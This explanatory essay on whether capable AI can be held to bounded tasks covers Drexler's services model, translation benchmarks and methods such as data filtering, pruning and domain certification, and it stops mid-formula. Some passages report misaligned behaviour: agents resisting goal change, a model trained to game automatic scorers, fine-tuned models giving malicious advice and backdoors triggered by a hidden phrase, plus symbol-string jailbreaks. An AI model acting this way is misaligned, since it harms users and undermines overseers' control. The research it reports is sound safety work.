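# Bounded AI Services and General Agents: Can a System Be Generally Capable and Still Keep to One Task?

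## What a bounded task, a service and a general agent are

An AI system can have broad knowledge and still do only one job. A program that translates contracts from German into Japanese has to handle whatever the contracts mention, so some knowledge of law, chemistry and engineering helps. An AI system that an owner has told to run a company needs much the same knowledge but uses it differently. The translation program takes in a text, puts out a translation and stops. The company-running system chooses its own next steps, spends money, deals with people and has no set end to its work. For more than a decade, researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have argued over how much this difference matters, and over whether a large enough collection of programs like the translator could do everything people expect of a system like the company manager.

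In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some state of the world. Agents vary in how long, how widely and how independently they act, so a program that plays one video game and one that runs a company can both be agents. A bounded task is one with limits on its purpose, inputs, outputs, resources, duration and permitted side effects. Translating one contract comes with nearly all of these limits, while somebody would have to add almost all of them to "Make this company as profitable as possible." Task scope is the range of things a system is set up to do, which may be much smaller than the range it knows about or could do.

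### The worry about open-ended goals

The best-known example in the debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change its goal, and would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The trouble comes from combining great ability with a goal that has no upper limit, even though nothing in the goal is hostile.

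Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the reasoning behind the example as two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be, a final goal being one that the agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom named five of these instrumental subgoals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

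An agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to keep existing, because it can act later to make success more likely. This holds even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. For example, a system told to maximise a company's profits over ten years cannot raise them after somebody switches it off in year two. Such an agent also has a reason to gather resources, because matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything. Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space would have reasons to gather resources from outside it, for instance to calculate better uses of the region or to build defences around it. He added that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get resources or that faces rivals of similar power.

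In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) accepted both theses but drew a different lesson from them. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then very high intelligence can go with the goal of translating one sentence. He argued that instrumental subgoals follow only from goals of indefinite scope and duration, which most practical tasks do not have, or need not have. Google's translation system, for example, had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given. Acquiring resources or protecting itself would not improve the translation and would waste computing time, so developers who train the system for quality and efficiency would, if anything, train such behaviour out.

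The argument depends on what "bounded" means, and a modest-sounding goal is not enough to make a system bounded. Drexler himself recalled Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that a machine could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by converting all the resources it could reach into chess-playing machinery. In a footnote, Bostrom considered an agent with an even more limited goal, to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification.

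Suppose the agent scores 1 if there are 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, and is 99% sure of success after its first count. Suppose also that each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount adds 0.9 of a percentage point to the expected score, the second adds 0.09 and the third 0.009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if counting carries no penalty, an agent that maximises its expected score will keep counting and keep gathering equipment that makes the counts more reliable. If each count lowers the score by 0.05 of a percentage point, the agent stops after the second recount.

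A bounded task therefore has to limit effort as well as the goal. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, includes this limit in its definition of a task. An order has limited scope if a system can accomplish it with a bounded amount of effort and resources, whereas an open-ended goal can always be fulfilled a little further with more effort.

### Tools, oracles, genies and services

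Several writers responded to the worry by describing kinds of system that would be useful without being open-ended agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI". He was reviewing an organisation that worked on the dangers of superintelligence, and criticised it for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the user to follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

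Karnofsky described the difference as one between two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from the existing data, which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool presents the calculation in a form people can use, including the recommended action, its probable consequences and the alternatives that also scored well. The calculation can be equally sophisticated in both programs. Applied to the company, the tool produces a business plan, while the agent starts signing leases. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose which program to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the organisation under review, disputed the proposal that same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, and people have continued to argue about how firm the distinction is.

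Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted AI systems by what they do with an instruction. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, summarises the types. An oracle only answers questions, and a pocket calculator is a very narrow example. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. According to the notes, even an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign. Bostrom thought the distinction between genies and sovereigns was slight. He also thought that each type could more or less imitate the others, so the types differ more in how people would try to control them than in what they could ultimately do.

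Drexler started from the work to be done and asked what could perform it, whereas Karnofsky and Bostrom had asked what sort of machine to build. He uses "service" to mean a task performed for a client, who may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, counts an AI system as a service if it produces "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A service must meet all three limits. The agent whose goal is 32 paperclips meets only the first, because its resources and time are unbounded.

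Shah's examples of services include superintelligent translation, which counts however much the system has to understand about history or engineering. A service can also be an agent, since Shah includes agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour over many trials, provided that they work in episodes. An episode is one self-contained run of a task, and once it ends, nothing the system did in it counts towards its later scores.

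Drexler contrasted services with the "AGI agent", or general agent, a single system that can take on almost any task and pursue open-ended goals over a long time. The same contrast, between bounded work in bounded time and open-ended goals over an unbounded period, appears in the glossary of LessWrong, the web forum that hosted much of this discussion. In the company example, a general agent would manage the whole business. Under the services model, one system might forecast demand, another draft contracts and another plan deliveries. Each would return its result and stop, and people would decide on the strategy. Drexler made the larger claim that such a collection, once it included services that create other services, could supply every capability expected of a general agent. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

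A service that meets this definition can still be harmful. Shah noted in passing that a service may pursue an instrumental subgoal if doing so helps with the task before the time limit. If a trading system has one afternoon to make a profit, surviving until next year would not help it do so, but getting extra money or computing power, or spreading false rumours, might help before the market closes.

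### Five meanings of "narrow"

People often call a system like the translator "narrow AI", but "narrow" can refer to at least five properties, and a system can have some without the others. A system has narrow knowledge if it has information about only one subject. It has narrow competence if it can currently do only one kind of thing, however much it knows; a person can read a great deal about surgery and still be unable to operate. Its goal is narrow if success depends on one specific result. Its resources and time are narrow if it must work within fixed limits on computing power, money, access and hours. A system can also be narrow because it doesn't learn while in use, so it treats the thousandth job as it would have treated the first.

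| System | Knowledge | Competence | Goal | Resources and time | Learning while in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess program (Deep Blue) | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow: win this game | Narrow: one computer, one clock | None during a game |
| Translation service | Broad | Narrow as set up, though the underlying model may be able to do more | Narrow: translate this text | Narrow: a short run for each text | Usually none between releases |
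| Coding assistant | Broad | Broad | Narrow for each request, if the user makes it so | Whatever the operator allows | Usually none in the model, though it may keep notes |
| Paperclip maximiser | Broad | Broad | Narrow in kind, unlimited in amount | Unlimited | Continual |

The paperclip maximiser has about the simplest goal in the table and by far the least bounded behaviour. A goal defines what counts as success but doesn't limit what the system may use or destroy to achieve it. Minsky's remark about chess makes the same point about Deep Blue, at the other end of the table. A system with Deep Blue's goal, but with broad competence and unlimited resources, would behave much like the paperclip maximiser.

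Drexler disagreed with Bostrom's earlier writing by holding that broad knowledge does not have this effect by itself. In 2003 Bostrom had allowed that specialised superintelligences, able to think only about a restricted set of problems, might be feasible. He wrote that a general one would be capable of making its own plans, and might therefore be better thought of as an autonomous agent. Drexler's example of a translator is meant to counter this inference from what a system could do to what it is, since a system may have the knowledge that planning requires while its task never calls for any plan beyond the current text.

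The coding assistant is the hardest of the four to classify. It performs a bounded task when asked to repair one failing test, but it is close to being a general agent when asked to keep a product ahead of its competitors, with a budget and no end date. Its knowledge and competence are the same in both cases, so the boundary has to come from the request and the limits the operator sets.

### Learning and competence

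The last column of the table relies on the distinction between competence, which is what a system can already do, and the capacity to learn, which Drexler discusses in a section of his report. People use "intelligent" for both. They call a bright child intelligent for the capacity to learn, even though the child can do rather little, and an expert intelligent for what the expert can do now. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. His definition and the later definitions of superintelligence that followed it describe competence. Drexler asked his readers to imagine a brilliant scientist whom a drug has left unable to form long-term memories. The scientist would still solve hard problems, and everyone would still call the scientist intelligent.

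In people, learning and performing a task nearly always go together, but AI developers routinely separate them. They run a learning process, save the result and release it as a fixed piece of software. In reinforcement learning, reward shapes the system's behaviour during training, but the trained system performs without receiving any. A person learns from one life, in sequence, and passes knowledge on by teaching, whereas developers can pool the experience of thousands of copies running in parallel, train a new version on all of it and release that version as a download.

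This matters for task boundaries because people can test a fixed system. If the software does not change between the laboratory and the customer, testers are at least observing the same system that customers will use. Drexler also used the distinction to argue that a general learning method need not produce a generally competent machine. Such a method makes it possible to acquire any given skill, but each skill still takes time, data and computing power, and somebody has to decide to commit them.

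Shah was not persuaded that this addressed the real concern. He replied that the systems that worry safety researchers are those that learn or plan while in use. Some developers train systems to learn during use. Even a system whose internal settings never change can write notes to an external memory, read them later and carry out a plan over many sessions. Shah's objection seems right, though limited in scope. Designers can choose to separate learning from use, but a developer who adds a memory partly undoes that separation.

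### Foundation models and fine-tuning

Drexler's report described a field in which researchers typically built a system for each problem. As Shah summarised the process, they defined a space of possible solutions, wrote down an objective and ran an optimisation method until they had a system that performed the task. The usual method now is to train a large model on broad data and then adapt it to many different tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 paper from a group at Stanford, named such models "foundation models". Its examples included BERT and GPT-3, which work with text. Most of the initial training is self-supervised, which means that developers hide part of the data, such as the next word of a sentence, and train the model to predict it, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

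Fine-tuning is the most common form of adaptation. Developers train the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples that fit the job, such as sentences paired with good translations, or programming problems paired with working code. This adjusts the same internal settings as the original training, but costs far less than starting again because the model has already learned grammar and general knowledge. *Foundation models*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, describes this as a reversal of the older practice, in which developers trained a separate model for each task instead of specialising one general model.

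The same overview mentions in-context learning, an ability that appears as models grow. A user puts a few worked examples into the input, and the model picks up the pattern and continues it, with no change to its internal settings. This slightly blurs Drexler's distinction because the model learns while in use, although the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input.

With foundation models, a translation service and a coding assistant may now be the same model with different fine-tuning, or even just different instructions. Neither has narrow knowledge any longer, and their competence may not be narrow either, because a model that has learned to translate well may keep many abilities that the translation service never uses. The limits that keep such a service to its task therefore have to come mainly from its goal, the resources and time it is given, and what its operators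 let it remember.

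## How a translation service can know a great deal and do one thing

Translation is Drexler's main example of a service that knows a great deal and still stays within its limits. He describes the task as a function that takes in one string of characters and returns another. The system can act on the world only through the text it returns, and it keeps nothing from one run to the next.

Within a run, though, the service may need to know almost anything. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel illustrated this with a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a playpen, but German has a separate word for each, *Stift* and *Laufstall*, so anyone translating into German has to choose. Either noun fits grammatically, but people choose the playpen because they know roughly how big these things are. Bar-Hillel thought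 nobody could supply a program with enough knowledge of this kind, and concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach.

A translation service needs different knowledge for a text about a distillation column than for one about a medieval land dispute. Drexler listed useful subjects ranging from psychology to geophysics, and expected developers to have strong incentives to add more. But however much the system knows, its knowledge only affects which words it writes in the translation.

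Developers can restrict a system by withholding knowledge, since a program trained without any chemistry can't do chemistry. This won't work for general translation, which requires broad knowledge. Developers can also leave the system's knowledge unrestricted and train it on one task, which is the method Drexler's example is meant to support. They don't have to define translation formally, because the boundary of the task is implicit in the paired sentences, quality measure and computing budget they supply. The boundary is then only as good as the examples and the measure.

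### Rewarding quality and charging for computation

A translator's knowledge of toy boxes doesn't explain why a very capable one would stop at translating. Drexler's explanation is that developers want good translations and also want them cheaply. He made the argument in words, but it fits in one line:

score = Q − p × C

Q is the quality of the translation, C is the computation the system used to produce it, and p is the price of a unit of computation. Training adjusts the system towards whatever behaviour scores highest, so the system learns to use extra computation only where it adds more to the quality than it costs.

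Suppose translation quality runs from 0 to 100, and the score subtracts half a point for each unit of computation. A system that reaches a quality of 80 with 20 units scores 70. If it uses two more units to work out which kind of pen could hold a toy box, and this raises the quality to 84, it scores 73. If it then uses another 30 units to plan how to get more servers, the quality stays at 84 and the score falls to 58. Training would favour the thought about toy boxes and eliminate the thought about servers. Without the penalty for computation, the score would be 84 with or without the planning, so training would neither discourage nor encourage it.

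Shah described the same pressure in terms of search. A process that looks for strange long-term plans, such as a way to escape its operators' control, will typically find none, so training drops it in favour of thinking that helps with the task. Drexler noted that a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record, because designing a machine well for one purpose means giving up what another purpose would need. He predicted that abilities far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", so that an efficient translation system, for example, would never plan a route for a vehicle.

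The argument first assumes that Q measures only the current translation, not later results. If a company scored its translator by how much customers spent over the following year, flattering them might well raise Q by more than the penalty for the computation it used. Drexler himself stated this condition, saying that the objective has to be bounded in space, time and scope, and should penalize side effects as well as resource use.

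The argument also assumes that a system uses more computation when it does work irrelevant to translation. A standard neural network performs about the same number of arithmetic operations for each word, whether they serve the translation or something else, so a penalty on operations doesn't discourage irrelevant work. The pressure has to come from limiting the network's size. In a small network, anything irrelevant takes up room that translation could use, and Drexler did want developers to limit size as well as running time. The pressure is weaker in a large network with room to spare. A penalty on operations does create pressure in newer models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, because longer reasoning takes more operations.

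The formula also penalizes using an ability but hardly penalizes having one. A translator that can plan a route, but doesn't do so while translating, uses no computation on route planning. The formula is therefore good support for the claim that computation during a run will stay on the task, but much weaker support for Drexler's stronger prediction that unrelated abilities will be missing.

Finally, the Q that developers measure has to match the quality that clients want. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a large mismatch in the annual contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The organisers first ranked the entries with automatic scoring programs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, came first in every language pair but one. Human judges then placed it well below the best systems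 overall. The most extreme case was translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, where human judges gave the system that led the automatic ranking 3.2 points out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 77.0. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that some automatic scorers would probably miss. Kocmi and colleagues suggested that the overall gap between Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic and human rankings arose because its developers had used similar scorers to train it.

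Nothing in this case suggests that Shy-hunyuan-MT had any goal beyond its next translation. Strong training held it to a task, as Drexler argued, but the task was to produce translations that scored well.

### The evidence from Google's translators

Drexler's evidence that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a single task came from translation systems that Google's researchers described in 2016 and 2017. In experiments, the 2016 system learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs and approached the quality of average human translators. Researchers then trained nearly the same design to handle 12 language pairs at once. This version had 278 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, which was no more than the single-pair version had. Twelve separate systems of that size would have had about 3.3 billion. The 12-pair system's translations came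 reasonably close in quality to those of the best single-pair systems.

The multilingual system apparently managed this by sharing what it learned across languages. Such a system converts a sentence into a long list of numbers, then converts that list into a sentence in the target language. Researchers found that the lists for equivalent sentences in several languages were close together and far from the lists for sentences with other meanings. Drexler took this as a sign that the system represented meaning in a form largely independent of any particular language. Its knowledge had become more general while its task remained the same. This gives his argument modest support, since representing everyday sentences in a shared form is much less than understanding geophysics.

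A 2017 design from Google suggested how the knowledge might grow. Researchers divided a network into many "experts" and ran only some of them on each input, which let them build a network of 137 billion parameters with little loss of computing efficiency. The experts came to specialise in different kinds of grammar and meaning. Drexler imagined later versions with experts in chemistry, history and mathematics, without strict separation between them, because knowing mathematics would help in translating chemistry textbooks. The design also weakens the economy argument as a limit on what a system can know. If most of a network is unused in any one run, penalising computation does little to restrict how much the network stores.

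### General models and dedicated translators

Drexler's examples were all systems built to translate. By 2025 that kind of system had become rare in the WMT contest. Kocmi and colleagues evaluated 60 systems, 36 submitted by teams and 24 added by the organisers, mostly general language models. People judged the leading systems in 16 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, did best overall, finishing in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs and matching or beating the human translation in ten of those. Professional translators' versions reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that had them.

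Dedicated systems still won in some categories. Algharb, which has 14 billion parameters, came first in English-to-Chinese translation with 88.4 points, against 83.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 82.1 for the human translation. Despite its trouble with human judges, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best of the smaller open systems (those with up to 20 billion parameters) and led them in ten language pairs.

These dedicated systems were general models that their developers had adapted. Algharb is a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Teams trained an existing model further for 23 of their entries and trained small add-on modules for three. For the other eight, they did no training and relied largely on written instructions. One of those eight, Erlendur, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tied with GPT-4.1 for third place in English-to-Icelandic translation, behind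 a human translator and Gemini 2.5 Pro. NLLB, an older model from Meta that only translates, scored 24.1 in that language pair, compared with 68.3 for Erlendur.

The 2026 contest continued in the same direction. The organisers' task page offered entrants a tutorial on fine-tuning Hunyuan (WMT, 2026). The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes an entry from the Russian company Yandex, which adapted a model with 235 billion parameters to translation and then used it to train one with 8 billion. Other entrants describe their systems as agents or teams of agents that translate. At least one developer took an older approach and built a Northern Sámi system from dictionaries and translation rules.

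*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports on a family of models that only translate, and compares the largest directly with 2026's general models, run both with and without written-out reasoning. The largest Hy-MT3 model has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. The table gives average scores out of 100 over four groups of tests. One group uses texts from the 2026 contest, but the scores are the team's own measurements, not the contest's ranking.

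| System | Reasoning before answering | Tencent's scoring method | Second scoring method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hy-MT3 (translation only) | No | 88.50 | 81.87 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No | 88.02 | 81.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No | 84.27 | 78.98 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Yes | 91.45 | 82.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Yes | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 91.84 | 83.25 |

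The dedicated model narrowly beat much larger general models when reasoning was off, but most of the leading general models overtook it when reasoning was on. The size of their lead is uncertain because both scoring methods use language models as judges, and one of the two judges in Tencent's method was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which also got the highest score under that method. Under the second method, which uses a different judge, the lead shrinks to less than 1.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5 comes first.

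These results show both halves of Drexler's formula. The best choice is a general model that reasons at length if computation is cheap, and a small model that only translates if it is expensive. In the 2025 contest, translating the main test set cost about $251 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $32 with GPT-4.1, largely because Gemini wrote out its reasoning. Gemini scored only slightly higher from English into Italian, 79.4 against 79.0. Into Icelandic it scored 77.6 against 68.0, a difference that many clients would pay for, though Kocmi and colleagues could not tell how much of Gemini's performance came from the reasoning.

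Developers are working on both sides of this trade-off. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam system that produces a set of candidate translations for each passage, then uses language models to compare them in pairs and vote for the best. This takes far more computation than translating once, but all of it goes into the translation. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) reports on a separate contest to make language models smaller and faster at translating. One track started from Google's Gemma 3, a general model with 12 billion parameters. The paper's subtitle, "No Free Lunch at Extreme Compression", indicates that models can be compressed only so far before quality suffers.

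What Drexler's argument left out was the cost of development. His formula charges for running a translator, and on running costs a small dedicated system does well. But adapting a general model costs much less than building a translator from nothing, so economy in development pulls towards systems with many abilities that translation doesn't need. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best translator of 2025, could also write software. The prediction that such abilities would be absent has failed for the leading systems. (General models have overtaken specialised ones in some other fields too.)

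A model can lose some of its extra abilities during further training, which researchers call forgetting. Developers don't necessarily want this, though it might look like a safety benefit because it brings the system closer to the pure translator that Drexler described. The 2026 programme includes a paper by Scholz, Thulke and colleagues on methods for reducing forgetting. According to its title, these methods fail to preserve a model's ability to follow instructions about translation.

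### Whether the output is a translation

A chatbot fits the description of translation as a function from strings to strings just as well as a translation system does, because the description requires the system to return text but doesn't require that text to be a translation of the input. Google's 2016 system kept to translation because it had learned from sentence pairs and could produce little else. A general model can also answer questions, write essays and decline requests, so it relies partly on instructions telling it to translate.

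Translation systems mostly keep to their task, but not always. In the 2025 contest, Kocmi and colleagues found that some systems copied long stretches of the source text instead of translating it, and others wrote in the wrong language, such as Swahili instead of Maasai. Small models also had trouble returning whole documents with their paragraph breaks in place. GPT-4.1 did this for 97% of documents, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 managed only 27%, and the organisers had to give it the rest one paragraph at a time.

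Dedicated models can also leave out parts of the source text or add to it. The Tencent team examined 5,000 translations by the previous version of its largest model and found omissions or additions in 21.2% of them. The team reports that the new version cut this share by 74%, which implies that about one translation in 18 still has the problem. For the 2026 contest, Lisa Vasileva built test cases for systems that refuse to translate, write more than the task requires or make things up. Translation systems from 2016 could mistranslate a request for medical advice, but they did not refuse to translate it, because they had never learned to refuse requests.

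Clients have begun to ask for more than a plain translation. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the texts in the 2026 contest would come with additional instructions on how to translate them. *Hy-MT3* uses a test with 7,344 examples of such requirements, which include keeping to a glossary, matching a style and leaving computer code intact. The last of these matters in games, where one broken formatting tag in a translated line can crash the program.

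A translation system that follows instructions has to work out which words are instructions and which are text to translate. Suppose a client wants a German version of an email that ends "Please reply in one sentence." A translator should put that sentence into German, but a general assistant would have reason to obey it, so a model that does both jobs has to tell from the context which one it is doing. This is a practical weakness of relying on instructions to keep a system to one task, and a pure translator hardly has it. The harm is usually small. If the system answers the email instead of translating it, the client gets a useless text and the run still ends there. Whether the failure could go further depends on what else the operator has connected to the system.

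### How many tasks are like translation

The translation example shows that wide knowledge can serve a bounded task, and the evidence is stronger now than when Drexler wrote. The systems that translate best today draw on far more knowledge than Google's did in 2016, and they still take in a text and return a text. Many of them could also do other things, so they are a harder test of the claim than the systems Drexler had in mind.

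The translation example can't establish how common such tasks are. Drexler thought it reasonable to expect that a wide range of tasks would follow the same model, but he called the extent of that range an open question. He expected broad knowledge to be harmless in itself in work from driving cars to engineering a city's transport system, but he thought the same kind of understanding could create enormous risks in autonomous corporations that pursue profit without constraint.

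Translation is an unusually favourable case for keeping a capable system to one task. The input contains nearly all the information specific to the job, so the system doesn't have to gather more. A competent reader can judge the result as soon as it arrives. Doing the job well never requires the system to spend money, persuade anybody or wait to see what happens next. Driving lacks some of these features because a car has to act continuously among other people, although each trip has an end. A transport plan lacks others because nobody can fully judge it until years after the city has built it. If Drexler is right that such tasks can follow the same model, something other than the nature of the work will have to set their boundaries.

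## Ways of keeping a capable system to one task, and how well they hold

Developers who want to keep a general model to one job can change the model or its surroundings. They can leave knowledge out of the model, remove abilities it already has or train it further on the job. They can also give it instructions, check what it writes, restrict what it can reach or limit the period over which its actions earn reward. Methods that change the model can limit what it knows and can do, while most of the others leave its abilities intact and limit its behaviour or its effects on the world. Developers need such methods because running costs are a reason to keep a system from using irrelevant abilities, but hardly a reason to build it without them.

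### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to remove that subject from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They tested the models' knowledge with a published set of fairly harmless questions on related topics. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A program searched every document for listed technical terms. The strictest filter discarded any document with two or more of them, which removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small language model, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as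 training.

The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. On the hardest version of the biology test, where a model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtering still held up after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards added after the main training.

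O'Brien and colleagues did not consider 10,000 steps a high barrier, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expected attackers to have more trouble getting good training text than computing time. The question set and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

A search tool could supply the facts that filtering removes, and this weakness matters more for everyday services. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well because, although they lacked the facts, they could still understand and use them.

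Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without precise knowledge. If they are right, developers can use filtering to keep a model from learning virology, but probably not to ensure that it never strays from its task.

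### Training or cutting out a specialist

A filter removes one subject from a generalist, whereas to make a specialist, developers would have to train on one subject alone. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a case where this fails. They gave small neural networks strings of ones and zeros, along with four switches that each selected a different set of four positions in the string. The network had to report whether the selected positions held an odd or even number of ones. All four switches together selected sixteen positions.

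When the researchers trained 40 networks on the sixteen-position problem alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. When they mixed in the four easier problems, 27 of the 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples. These networks probably learned first to get an odd-or-even answer for each set of four, and then only had to combine the four answers. Without the easier problems, a network had to discover the whole sixteen-position pattern at once.

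This may partly explain why the best systems in any one field today are general ones. Michaud and colleagues warned that their problem was contrived and that they didn't know how strong the effect is in real work. They pointed out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad library of text.

If a specialist has to start as a generalist, developers can try to cut it down afterwards, for example by pruning, which removes parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the network's error on the skill they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons that changed it least. A little further training then repaired the damage. They tested this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of problems. Even after pruning as far as the wanted skill allowed, retraining could often bring back part of the unwanted skill, because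 the network used the same neurons for both. How much came back depended heavily on the random numbers from which training had started.

In the small networks, an extra training step before pruning solved this problem. The researchers trained the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. They could then delete more neurons, and retraining no longer recovered the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

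The researchers also pruned a real language model, Meta's small, general-purpose Llama-3.2-1B, to specialise it in predicting Python code. For a given size and quality, this took less data than training a new model or using distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. But once the pruned models were retrained, those that had lost components at random did about as well as those that had lost the components that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons to keep. The researchers did not test what else the pruned models could do, so they did not show that the models' competence was any narrower.

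Michaud and colleagues connected these results to the larger question of whether a general model's ability comes from many separate skills or from a single method that it applies to everything. If the skills are separate, developers should in principle be able to extract one and leave the rest, but if the model relies on a single method, a specialist as good as the generalist may be hard to make.

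Developers can also leave the network whole and train it to lose particular knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, but this has worked poorly so far. O'Brien and colleagues describe existing methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and difficult to evaluate. One explanation is that later training tends to mask an ability rather than remove it. O'Brien's team tested a leading method, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of unwanted material. It matched filtering on ordinary tests, but wore off quickly when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Training the models on false biology also failed, and often raised their scores on the biology test.

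### Fine-tuning for one task

The Wikipedia result means that a company adapting a model to its own work may remove an earlier developer's safeguard without intending to or noticing. Fine-tuning mainly changes how a model responds to inputs that resemble its new training examples. It leaves many other abilities in place, as the general models behind recent translation systems show.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far from the task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to answer programming requests with insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. Although the training examples contained only code, the resulting models sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The broad effect did not appear in a comparison run where the user in each training example asked for insecure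 code for a computer security class. This suggests that the models learned from the apparent deception of the user as well as from the code.

The same team also trained models to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. These models behaved badly on other subjects too, but only when the phrase appeared, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

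Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to teach the narrow task without the broad effect. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong run that produced a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions in considerably overlapping ways, so it had apparently altered something the model uses for both. The model's activity on a test question before fine-tuning also partly predicted how well it would answer that question afterwards.

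These experiments show that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can have broad effects. They do not show that an ordinary translation model will turn hostile, since most companies fine-tune on good examples. But suppose a contractor supplies thousands of translated manuals that leave out safety warnings without marking the omission. A model trained on them might learn only to omit warnings, or it might learn to mislead readers more generally. The company would miss the second problem if it tested the model only on translation.

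### Instructions and topic filters

The easiest method is for the operator to place an instruction, such as "answer only questions about health", ahead of whatever the user types. This restricts the model's behaviour but not its ability to answer other questions. Users have found many ways around such instructions, including strings of odd symbols that make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Operators can add a second program that checks both requests and answers, but for most such filters, the only evidence that they work is their record against known attacks.

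Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, set out to prove a limit that would hold against every possible prompt. Their method uses two models. The first is a capable general model, L, which writes the answers. The second is a small "guide" model, G, which has learned only from text on the permitted subject. L proposes an answer y to a prompt x, and the system accepts it only if

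log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ k × N

L(y|x) is the probability that L gives that answer to that prompt, G(y) is the probability that the guide would write the same text, N is the number of tokens in the answer and k sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times, and after that the system declines to answer. Emde and colleagues proved that the whole system, M, then satisfies

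M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

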